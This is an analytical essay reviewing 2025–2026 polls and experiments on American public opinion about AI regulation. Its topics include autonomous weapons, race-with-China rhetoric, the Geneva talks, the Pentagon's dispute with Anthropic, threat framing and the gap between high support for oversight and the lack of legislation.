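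Gallup's result fits this account, though Vigers and Lall don't describe the two questions as a randomised experiment. If the same people answered both, some may have taken the second question as a hint to reconsider. The effect also seems to be on support for a weapon, and it is weak evidence about support for AI rules at home.

Two other American polls show that support for autonomous weapons depends heavily on the question asked. Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026) was for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank. The *National Tracking Poll* (2026) was for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants AI safeguards.

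| Question | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Should the US develop them? (Gallup, 2025) | 39% | 48% |
| Should it do so if other nations develop them first? (Gallup, 2025) | 53% | 32% |
| Should it develop and deploy them? (Morning Consult, February 2026) | 21% | 62% |
| Should they ever decide on their own to take a life? (Americans for Responsible Innovation, March 2026) | 29% | 57% |

Support ranges from 21% to 53%, but these differences are not evidence that opinion changed over time. The 62% in the third row includes 49% who wanted the United States to research such weapons without deploying them, an option that Gallup's question apparently lacked. In the same Morning Consult poll, 71% agreed that the country should research and develop these weapons to defend itself against enemies who might use them, even if it chose not to deploy them.

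### Race language as an argument against regulation

Politicians and companies also cite rival countries when they argue about ordinary AI rules. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the idea that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. As examples of race language, Abiri quotes OpenAI's warning of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and Google's statement that policy will determine the outcome of a global AI competition. In 2025, supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation warned that the United States would otherwise lose the race to China. The House of Representatives passed the ban, but it did not become law. It might have blocked many of the state laws on companion chatbots, which have little to do with China.

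Abiri, a law professor, argues that the sacrifice depends on three promises and that all of them are false:

- **A lasting lead.** AI capabilities spread quickly. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so a country would give up safety for an advantage that soon disappears.
- **Faster innovation.** Clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment. Abiri gives the example of environmental standards, which he credits with creating the carmakers Tesla and BYD.
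- **More security.** Without oversight, AI makes disinformation and cyberattacks easier in the near term and could help more groups make biological weapons later. Eventually, countries could rush to deploy systems that nobody can control.

If every country reasons this way, each removes its safeguards to keep up, and all become less safe. The fearful country faced the same problem, but with weapons instead of safety rules.

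The obvious reply is that the competition is real. Jungherr and colleagues write that autonomous drones have given Ukraine a tactical advantage against Russia, and that the United States reportedly used AI to select targets in its 2026 air strikes on Iran. Abiri accepts that AI poses real national security challenges and disputes only that deregulation is the right response. The point about short leads can also support the case for deregulation, because a rule that delays a model by a few months could erase a lead of that length. The argument about innovation is weaker for AI than for cars, because much of the research Abiri draws on concerns environmental regulation.

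Whether competition is a good reason to reject a rule therefore depends on the rule. A country that forbids its army to use AI for targeting may be at a disadvantage against one that allows it, but a ban on chatbots that flatter children seems unlikely to create such a disadvantage. Even the federal order against state AI laws made an exception for protecting children. Audits of the most advanced models are a harder case, because they could slow down systems with military uses but also find dangerous flaws in them.

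In Washington, mentioning China seems to help almost any proposal. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Samm Sacks of the think tank New America: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The article grants that some people who promote the idea of a race have legitimate concerns, but says others want government contracts, looser regulation or returns on their investments.

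### Whether race messages persuade the public

An early experiment found little sign that race messages persuade voters. In 2018, Zhang and Dafoe randomly assigned Americans to read one of three short news articles or none (*AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, 2019). One article argued that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China. Another quoted Elon Musk and warned that an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people. Participants then rated two proposals, one to invest more in military AI and one to work hard to cooperate with China.

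The article about staying ahead of China did not significantly change support for either policy. Only the warning with Musk's quotation had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%. The similar warning with Hawking's quotation had no clear effect, so the result may have depended on the speaker or the exact wording. It may also have been due to chance, because the researchers tested three articles on two policies, which gave them six chances of finding an effect.

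The experiment also lacked a neutral group, because everyone, including those who read no article, was first told that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, with billions of dollars going into systems such as autonomous weapons. The article about staying ahead may have had no effect because all participants had already heard about the race. The experiment therefore tested the effect of hearing more about the race, and can't show what happens when people first start to think of AI as a race.

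Most participants did not treat investment and cooperation as alternatives. Among the survey's 2,000 participants, support for one had almost no correlation with support for the other (−0.05), according to *Appendix C* of the survey report. The correlation was −0.12 among those who read the warning with Musk's quotation. A person could want both policies, much as people in the later Morning Consult poll wanted research without deployment.

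Pollsters have recently asked Americans to choose between AI safety rules and the race with China. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports on an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling company Change Research. A majority preferred stricter AI rules even if this meant the country might lose its lead over China. More Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it, even when the question mentioned this trade-off. In a poll by the same company a year earlier, most voters also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's development of AI.

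Gallup's 2025 survey gave a similar result without mentioning China. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred speed. Opponents of regulation could object that slower development sounds harmless until people are told that a rival will get ahead. The Change Research poll partly addresses this objection because it mentioned China. But losing a lead in AI is abstract, and people might answer differently if asked about losing a war.

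Americans also disagree about how important the race is. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43% called it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, and another 34% called it somewhat important. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call it extremely or very important (54% to 34%). When asked which country was ahead, 12% chose the United States, 36% chose China, and 33% were not sure. The popularity of safety rules suggests that believing a rival is ahead is not enough to turn people against them.

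These results suggest that having a rival can raise public support for matching its weapons without turning most people against safety rules. Talk of a race may have more influence on lawmakers, who hear it from companies and may fear being blamed if the country falls behind.

### The Geneva decision on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons are the part of military AI that the public accepts least, but that may not make them easy to restrict. On 21 November 2026, after a week of talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states, governments agreed to work on rules for these weapons over the next two years. The conference's chair, Julien Thöni, said that the members would start drafting an international instrument (The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026)).

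The agreement does not commit anyone to binding rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that states agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Before the meeting, seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had unsuccessfully proposed opening negotiations on a rulebook for weapons that can kill without human control. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted negotiations to begin by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the outcome a significant achievement but acknowledged that people could view it positively or negatively. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, complained that states had agreed to talk for a 14th year while such weapons enabled atrocities.

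Around 100 countries supported legally binding rules, but major arms producers such as the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The convention decides by consensus, so a single member can block any agreement it considers too strict, however many others support it.

The American government opposed binding rules even though most Americans reject weapons that decide to kill by themselves, so more public support would not necessarily have changed the outcome. Most Americans may also not consider the issue important enough to change their vote, and the Gallup result lets the government answer critics by saying that rivals are building these weapons too.

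Willing countries could write a treaty outside the convention, as they did for landmines in the 1990s. That would avoid the veto, but the main military powers could refuse to join, and fearful countries would still wonder what those powers were building. A slower agreement that included them would do more to reduce that fear, provided it had a way to check compliance. Verification may be difficult, because a software update could remove a drone's need for human permission to fire.

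### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

While diplomats discussed a treaty, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tried to limit military use of its AI through its contract. In late February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company to give the military broader access or lose a $200 million contract. Anthropic refused to let its models be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. By early March, the Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic had challenged the designation in federal court, according to Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026).

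In the Change Research poll of 1,541 registered voters, taken from 8 to 12 March, 47% sided with Anthropic, 31% with Hegseth and the Pentagon, and 21% were unsure. On 25 February, before the designation, Morning Consult asked a different question. Among adults who had heard of the dispute, 50% thought penalising the company would be government overreach and 35% thought it was necessary for national security. But 56% of all adults had heard little or nothing about the dispute, so many answers in both polls were probably first impressions.

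Democrats and Republicans agreed on the safeguard but not on the dispute. In the Morning Consult poll, 81% of each party said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. But when Change Research asked voters to choose a side, 78% of Democrats chose Anthropic and 62% of Republicans chose Hegseth. The question named a member of a Republican administration, so many people may have answered according to their party. Some Republicans also objected to the company's role rather than to the limits it set. One told Change Research that a company with a military contract does not "get to dictate foreign policy".

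The polls can't show how much of Anthropic's support came from opposition to autonomous weapons, because its conditions also covered surveillance. Morning Consult also asked about both uses together, and found that 53% of respondents thought AI companies should be allowed to restrict them, while 29% thought companies should have to give the military full access.

A company's limits are a fragile safeguard, even when they are popular, because the government can buy from a competitor that has none. A law would apply to every supplier, and several voters told Change Research that Congress should set the rules. People who supported Anthropic's limits did not necessarily trust AI companies. When Morning Consult asked whom people trusted most with decisions about AI, 14% chose AI companies and 14% chose the military. The most common choice was an independent scientific or ethics board, at only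 22%, and a quarter of people did not know whom to trust.

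## Does seeing AI as a threat raise support for restrictions?

Campaigners for stricter AI rules often choose alarming messages, and their critics worry that such messages will distort policy. Both sides rely on the same argument:

1. A description of AI can make it seem more threatening.
2. People who feel more threatened by AI want more restrictions on it.
3. Therefore, a description of AI can raise support for restrictions.

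People who saw more risk in AI were slightly more supportive of its military uses, so seeing AI as a threat does not always go with support for restrictions. Surveys about civilian AI fit that pattern better. *Public Opinion and the Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) used a national survey of Americans to study how perceived risk and trust relate to support for regulation, and later work cites it as evidence that people who see more risk want more rules. Showing that alarming people changes which policies they support would require an experiment.

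### An assistant called Corion

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 2,702 Americans. Participants read about Corion, a fictional "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations and searches for information. The researchers varied whether Corion governed itself (autonomy) and whether it could feel (sentience).

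The autonomous Corion could turn itself on at any time. When a cool breeze lowered the room's temperature, it switched itself on, dropped its calculations and decided to read about wind and heat. The Corion without autonomy stayed off until someone turned it on for a new calculation. The Corion that could feel had moods and took intense pleasure in the breeze, while the one that couldn't feel didn't notice it.

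Participants then rated how harmful AI might be, for example to future generations, and how far they agreed with three statements supporting bans on advanced AI. One called for a global ban on developing "AI-enhanced humans", and another concerned AI that can feel. Both sets of questions used a scale from 1 to 7 and were about AI in general, not Corion.

The table shows effect sizes (*d*). Those for Experiments 3 and 4 are rough conversions from the published test statistics.

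| Experiment | Participants | Corion's added quality | Perceived harm | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | Autonomy | +0.28 | +0.12, not significant |
| 2 | 256 | Feeling | +0.32 | +0.30 |
| 3 | 741 | Autonomy | +0.24 | No clear effect |
| 3 | 741 | Feeling | No clear effect | −0.15 |
| 4 | 1,451 | Autonomy | +0.11 | No clear effect |
| 4 | 1,451 | Feeling | No clear effect | No clear effect |

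People saw autonomous AI as more harmful every time, but autonomy never clearly changed their support for bans. AI's capacity to feel raised support for bans once, lowered it once, in Experiment 3, and left it unchanged once. Pauketat and colleagues suspected that the drop came from labelling the two qualities, which may have clashed with people's belief that anything with feelings is also autonomous. When they removed the labels in Experiment 4, the drop disappeared. They also mention that ChatGPT had changed the news about AI by the time of Experiment 3.

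The paper concludes that autonomy had no effect on policy preferences and that feeling had an inconsistent effect. Its meta-analysis of the four experiments found a larger average effect for feeling (0.90) than for autonomy (0.70), but it pooled all seven outcomes, including how much of a mind people saw in Corion, so it doesn't give a separate estimate for policy preferences.

### How large an effect to expect

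Seeing AI as a threat would raise support for bans only slightly, even if the argument linking the two is sound, because the effect passes through several steps and shrinks at each one. The results seem to show no effect, but they could have missed one this small.

In Experiment 1, perceived harm and support for bans had a correlation of 0.51, and autonomy raised perceived harm by 0.28. If the correlation arose entirely because feeling threatened makes people want bans, autonomy should have raised support for bans by about 0.28 × 0.51, or 0.14. The observed effect was 0.12, close to that prediction, but the experiment had fewer than 130 people per group, far too few to distinguish an effect of this size from chance.

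The same calculation for Experiment 4 gives 0.11 × 0.58, or about 0.06. The observed effect of autonomy was close to zero, with a margin of error of roughly 0.1, so an effect of 0.06 remains possible. Reliably detecting an effect that small would take more than 4,000 people per group, and this experiment had about 725.

Describing one AI as autonomous raised perceived harm so little in these experiments that it is unlikely to have much effect on policy preferences. Seeing AI as a threat could still raise support for restrictions, but the correlation between the two may exaggerate the effect. Someone who dislikes new technology in general may call AI harmful and support bans without either opinion causing the other. In that case, making AI seem more threatening would raise support for restrictions even less.

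Experiment 3 raises a different problem for the argument, because reading that Corion could feel made participants less supportive of bans without changing perceived harm. If this wasn't due to chance, a description can affect policy preferences without making AI seem more or less threatening. The same participants became more inclined to think that AIs deserve moral treatment, and some may have been reluctant to ban something they sympathised with. Sympathy might lead others to support a ban, to prevent anyone from creating machines that suffer.

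### Whether a better test would find more

Participants read only a short text, but they clearly took it in. In Experiment 1, the average rating of Corion's autonomy was 12 out of 100 without the autonomous description and 75 with it. A longer text may not change people's views if only its wording differs. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 718 Americans seven or eight pages of excerpts from articles about language models or recommendation systems. Half read versions with human-like wording, such as saying that models "think", and half read versions without it. The wording made little or no difference to their views on losing control of AI, AI replacing workers, or who is responsible for harm.

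Another 97 people read articles warning of catastrophe, one of which compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterward, they saw AI's effect on society more negatively and were less confident that testing can make it safe. One reading session can therefore change opinions if the content is alarming enough. The drop in confidence is less certain, because before and after the reading the researchers asked different questions about testing. They did not ask about regulation.

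The questions about bans are probably a bigger weakness of the Corion experiments. A global ban on AI-enhanced humans is a drastic measure and has little to do with an office assistant that turns itself on. Someone alarmed by Corion might want an off switch, a safety test or a law that makes its maker pay for damage, and still disagree with all three statements.

The participants came from Prolific, like those in the metaphor survey, and on average described themselves as somewhat liberal, which limits how far the results apply to other Americans. The makeup of the sample is a poor explanation for the gap between the threat and policy ratings, because the same people gave both.

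People's existing opinions may also have limited the effects. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a March 2024 experiment by Anil Menon and a colleague, Zhang. They told Americans that AI capable of threatening jobs would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, or gave no date. People who read that it was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those who read that it was decades away. Menon called beliefs about automation "stubborn".

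People who have thought less about a risk may be easier to persuade. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people at a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who knew little about the topic, 60% raised their estimate, while none of the self-described experts did and 20% of them lowered theirs. The share who thought the risk should be a global priority rose only from 93% to 96%, since almost everyone already agreed. People who choose to attend such an event are unusual, but the result shows that perceived threat can rise sharply while views on whether the risk should be a priority barely change.

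### Experiments that measured support for regulation

A larger experiment found a clear effect on a less demanding question. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Participants read either no statement or an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced one about AI and automation by a fictitious politician. In the pessimistic statement, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers.

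The researchers then asked participants whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and whether they would sign a petition on the subject. Among participants given no statement, 64% wanted intervention and 45% were willing to sign. The table shows how much each statement changed these figures, in percentage points.

| Statement | Want intervention | Mention job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
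|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No clear change |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |

The pessimistic statement raised support for intervention, as the argument predicts. But the politician in that statement also promised new policies, so participants may have responded to the promise as well as to the threat. The statements did not significantly change how likely participants thought they were to lose their own jobs. If they did feel a threat, it was apparently to other people's jobs or the economy.

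The effect was also limited. All three statements, even the optimistic one, slightly raised support for policies such as redistribution and education, so simply reading about the subject may have been enough to raise it. The pessimistic statement did not make people more willing to sign a petition, and only about 3% of all participants signed one. When the researchers surveyed 2,991 participants again about two months later, the groups no longer differed in their policy preferences. Campaigners would probably have to repeat a message many times to keep its effect, but a one-off experiment cannot test the effect of repetition.

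In a preregistered experiment with 2,142 Americans, positive messages about AI's effect on the environment lowered support for regulating AI and raised support for subsidies (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*). Companies that advertise AI's benefits may therefore influence policy preferences as much as campaigners who warn about it.

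Policy preferences can also change when perceived threat does not. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) had some of 1,041 working-age British adults use generative AI. Using it did not make them feel more at risk, but it made them more positive about the technology and more supportive of progressive social policy. Perhaps seeing what AI can do made them think about workers in general, as Battiston and colleagues' participants seem to have done.

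The kind of threat matters too. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans, who repeatedly saw four at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children were rated most compelling, and messages about human extinction least. It also found that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until news stories about suicides linked to chatbots appeared in August 2025. This fits the success of the companion chatbot laws.

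Trippenbach and colleagues, who want to mobilise the public against AI risks, conclude that campaigners should talk about jobs and children. Their ranking shows which messages people find more compelling than others, but it can't show whether any message would raise support for a law. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

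### Whether distant dangers distract from present ones

Some critics of extinction warnings worry that the warnings will draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read either no headlines or five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits.

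The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This is some evidence that the headlines distracted people from those harms, but the result did not appear in the third and largest experiment. Participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones regardless of what they had read.

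Pauketat and colleagues asked whether a greater sense of threat affects support for policies, while Hoes and Gilardi asked whether concern about one threat displaces concern about another. Neither result implies the other. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants about AI governance and a petition for responsible AI, but their article focuses on perceived risks and does not report those results in its main text. Their experiments are therefore good evidence that people can worry about both kinds of harm, but readers can learn little from them about which laws those worries lead people to support.

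The critics' main concern may also be about institutions. A reader can worry about extinction and biased hiring software at once, but legislative committees have limited time for hearings and research funders have limited budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, cites Hoes and Gilardi's results as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open whether it occurs in funding and regulation.

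*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds that attention to immediate harms has not fallen as discussion of existential risk has grown, and has sometimes risen alongside it. This makes it less plausible that such discussion greatly distracts from immediate harms, though attention to them might have risen even more without it.

### Whether people think current rules are strict enough

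Fear of AI may have more effect on how strict people want the rules to be than on whether they want rules at all. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed a telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany from June 2023, using a Bayesian network, a statistical map of which answers help predict others. About 90% of respondents wanted legal requirements for AI. The survey also asked for their views on the European Union's AI regulation, which was still a proposal.

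| View of the EU regulation | Share of respondents | Want legal requirements for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Not strict enough | 32% | 93% |
| Appropriate | 49% | 92% |
| Too strict | 11% | 73% |
| Don't know | 8% | 88% |

Cremaschi and colleagues attribute 32.9% of the variance in support for legal requirements to views of the EU regulation, 13.4% to voting intention and 0.4% to fear that AI will become uncontrollable. These figures seem to be shares of the variation that the model can predict. The published probabilities imply that views of the regulation account for only about 4% of the variation in individual answers, which is unsurprising when nine in ten people give the same answer.

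Fear was much more closely linked to judgments of the regulation itself. Of the people who strongly agreed that AI might become uncontrollable, 48% thought the regulation was not strict enough, compared with 17% of those who strongly disagreed. But people who found the regulation appropriate supported legal requirements almost as often as those who found it too weak. If fear affects support only through these judgments, as the network suggests, the published figures imply that about 91% of the most fearful people and 88% of the least fearful would want legal requirements.

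Cremaschi and colleagues ruled out some directions of influence in advance, but people who think the rules are weak may fear AI more for that reason. Only 23% of respondents had heard of the EU regulation, so many of their judgments must have been first impressions.

Still, the German results suggest why experiments can miss an effect of fear on policy preferences. Almost everyone already agrees that AI needs some rules, so fear can hardly increase that agreement, while a global ban may be more than most frightened people want. Asking whether current rules are strict enough avoids both problems. Pauketat and colleagues did not ask that, so they could have missed an effect if reading about an autonomous Corion made people want stricter rules but not a ban.

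## Public demand for AI oversight in the United States in 2026

In Germany, nearly everyone wanted some rules for AI, and fear was more closely related to how strict people thought the rules should be than to whether they wanted any. American pollsters asked about both in 2026, a midterm election year. They found that majorities in both parties wanted more oversight, but Congress had done little to regulate AI by the end of October.

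### The main polls

In early October 2026, 66% of Americans polled by Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, wanted more regulation of AI, up six points from December 2025, and 12% wanted less (*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Majorities of Democrats (74%), Republicans (61%) and independents (56%) wanted more.

In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults conducted between 24 and 28 September, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, according to Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say "too quickly" (76% to 54%). Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, add that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human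 control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Only about half said this of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026) found that 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed this. It also found that 52% were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so.

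If 52% of Americans worry more about misuse and 86% want standards for companies, at least 38% must do both. That is nearly three-quarters of those who worry more about misuse, although the tool framing suggests that they would want rules for users rather than developers.

Two other polls asked about AI that makes decisions about people. In June, The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026) reported that more than 73% of 2,122 adults in a Johns Hopkins University survey wanted a legal right to deal with a real person in medicine, courts, schools and benefits offices. This is close to the right of appeal that the oracle framing suggests. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one in ten of 5,154 adults surveyed in July would let AI make the final decision, without human supervision, on matters such as hiring,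 loans or parole.

The Rutgers researchers also asked people to choose between strict regulation because of AI's risks and minimal regulation to promote innovation. 59% chose strict regulation and 25% chose minimal regulation, a smaller majority for regulation than in the Quinnipiac poll. The Rutgers question offered an attractive alternative to strict regulation, while the Quinnipiac question mentioned a downside but asked only for support or opposition.

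### Whether people who use or like AI want less oversight

If seeing AI as a useful tool or a friendly companion made people feel that it needs no rules, the people who use it most should want fewer rules. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) reports that the University of Southern California tested this with 2,980 Americans in October. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,320 adults in June and July, and its topline report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also gives results by how often people use AI.

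| Poll | Answer | All adults | Frequent users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator | Want more regulation | 66% | 62% |
| Annenberg | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 68% | 63% |
| USC | Government is doing too little to regulate AI | 76% | 73% |

Frequent users wanted oversight only slightly less than everyone else. Support was only a little higher among people who never used AI, at 71% in the Annenberg survey and 76% in the USC survey. The eight-point gap between non-users and heavy users in the Annenberg survey could be due to chance, since the margin of error for groups of that size is about nine points.

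Views on regulation depend more on enthusiasm for AI than on use of it. Among people who told Navigator they love AI, 57% wanted more regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, based on an earlier survey from February and March, found a much wider gap. Of those who expected AI's effect on the country to be very negative, 83% thought the government had done too little, compared with 43% of those who expected it to be very positive. In the very positive group, 53% thought the amount of regulation was about right. But this group was only 7% of the sample, or roughly 90 people, so its figures could easily be off by ten percentage points.

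Everyday familiarity with AI therefore does not make most people content without rules, although great optimism about it may. None of these polls asked whether people saw AI as a tool or a companion, and neither use nor optimism shows which view a person holds. In the Rutgers survey, 31% of employed adults said their job required them to use AI, and 48% of daily users were worried about it. A national poll would also include hardly any of the GPT-4o users who objected to safety limits, so it can't rule out that attachment to AI lowers demand for oversight in a small group.

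Heavy use of AI may have more effect on whom people trust to regulate it. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports a Morning Consult poll from May that asked whose judgment people would trust more on AI regulation. Overall, 34% chose their member of Congress, 26% chose the head of an AI company and 40% were unsure. Among people who used AI several times a day, 44% chose the company head and 34% chose their member of Congress. That group had only about 270 people, so the ten-point lead is roughly within the margin of error. The network released the poll for a gala whose sponsors included Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia.

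### Which kinds of oversight people prefer

A poll that asks about one safeguard at a time can't show which features of a policy matter most to people. *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a preregistered experiment that the political scientists Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg released in July 2026, can do this better. In December 2025, they showed 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 Americans, nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI and asked which one in each pair they preferred. The proposals varied at random in three ways:

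- **Purpose:** to protect people from AI harms or to strengthen innovation.
- **Who develops the rules:** government authorities or technology firms.
- **Level:** national or international.

Across all seven countries, people chose safety proposals roughly 56% of the time and innovation proposals roughly 44%.

These figures understate the preference for safety, because both proposals had the same purpose in about 43% of pairs. When both were about safety, exactly half of the safety proposals were chosen, whatever people preferred. If *x* is the share of people who chose safety when the purposes differed, then 0.43 × 50% + 0.57*x* = 56%, so *x* is about 60%.

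A 60% majority is still much smaller than the one Quinnipiac found with a direct question. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reports that 81% of Americans in that poll put safety ahead of staying at the forefront of AI, and 14% put innovation first. Americans in the experiment had one of the strongest preferences for safety, so the figure for them alone is probably above 60%. People in the experiment also had to weigh other features, and some may have answered carelessly. About 44% of the Americans failed a demanding attention check, although excluding everyone who failed barely changed the results.

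The other two features had about a quarter as much effect. Americans preferred government rules to rules from firms, but had no clear preference between national and international rules. Across the seven countries, people preferred government rules for AI in policing and warfare, but the preference was not clear for AI at work. Even those with high trust in technology companies slightly preferred government rules. The least popular combination was national, innovation-focused rules from firms, which Lundgren and Tallberg consider close to current American policy.

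The experiment offered only governments and firms as rule-makers, leaving out independent experts, the most popular choice in Navigator's poll. When Navigator asked people to pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI, 48% included independent experts, 33% a new federal agency, 21% AI companies and 21% an international organisation. Another 17% trusted none of the options. Independent experts have no legal power of their own, so people would have to rely on Congress, which they trust much less, to make companies obey them.

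### Why high support has not become law

Few voters rank AI among their main concerns. Navigator asked people to choose the five issues the president and Congress should focus on. The share choosing AI tripled from 7% in December 2025 to 21% in October 2026, level with crime and taxes but still far behind inflation (61%), jobs and the economy (44%) and healthcare (41%).

Since 66% of Americans wanted more regulation and only 21% put AI in their top five issues, at least 45% wanted more regulation but left AI out of their top five. A politician who ignores these people's wishes on AI can still win their votes on prices or healthcare. On election day, PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reported that about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, so only about three in ten named anything else.

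Even people who care about AI have little reason to switch parties over it. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better on the issue. Democrats want regulation more than Republicans do, but Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that in February they were more sceptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI effectively.

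The lack of a clear partisan divide could also help. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist who works on the Annenberg surveys, thinks either party could gain by convincing the public that it has the right approach. But if one party claims the issue, the other may turn against it.

Companies can also weaken rules that most voters never follow closely, as may have happened when California dropped outside audits from its first companion chatbot law. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a July survey of 1,690 adults, 43% said industry-drafted rules mainly benefit the companies and 9% said they mainly protect the public. But company opposition can't be the whole explanation, because some leaders of AI companies had called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. Ortutay and Sanders report that President Trump resisted a slowdown because he feared China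 would gain an advantage.

Agreement also shrinks when pollsters ask for details. In the Quinnipiac poll, 47% wanted AI companies only to slow down, while 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. In the Annenberg survey from early 2026, 52% said the federal government should lead on AI, 15% said the states should, and 33% were unsure. Yet Public Citizen, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, reports in its *AI Polling Memo* (2026) that voters trust the states over the federal government on AI by more than three to one. Some people may want the federal government to lead and still expect their state to do a better job, but these polls don't show whether voters want a federal law to override state laws.

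Mentioning China can reduce support further. In March, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters whether the bigger risk was limited regulation or strict rules that might let a country like China lead the world in AI. Limited regulation was chosen by 43% and strict rules by 33%, while 23% were not sure. That ten-point lead compares with a 67-point lead for safety over innovation in the Quinnipiac poll. The word "strict" and the mention of government may also have put people off. In Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), conservatives accepted specific measures more readily than "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy. Liberals liked specific measures too, but some doubted that the government would enforce them competently.

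The Senate did not have to settle such details in 2025 when it voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a bill, as Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* recounts. Senators only had to agree that states should be free to regulate AI, even if they disagreed about what the rules should be. The state laws on companion chatbots were another exception. It helped that their subject was narrow and that parents could describe the harm.

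### The White House accord

The federal government has answered these demands mainly with voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The same day, he ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes commitments to internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

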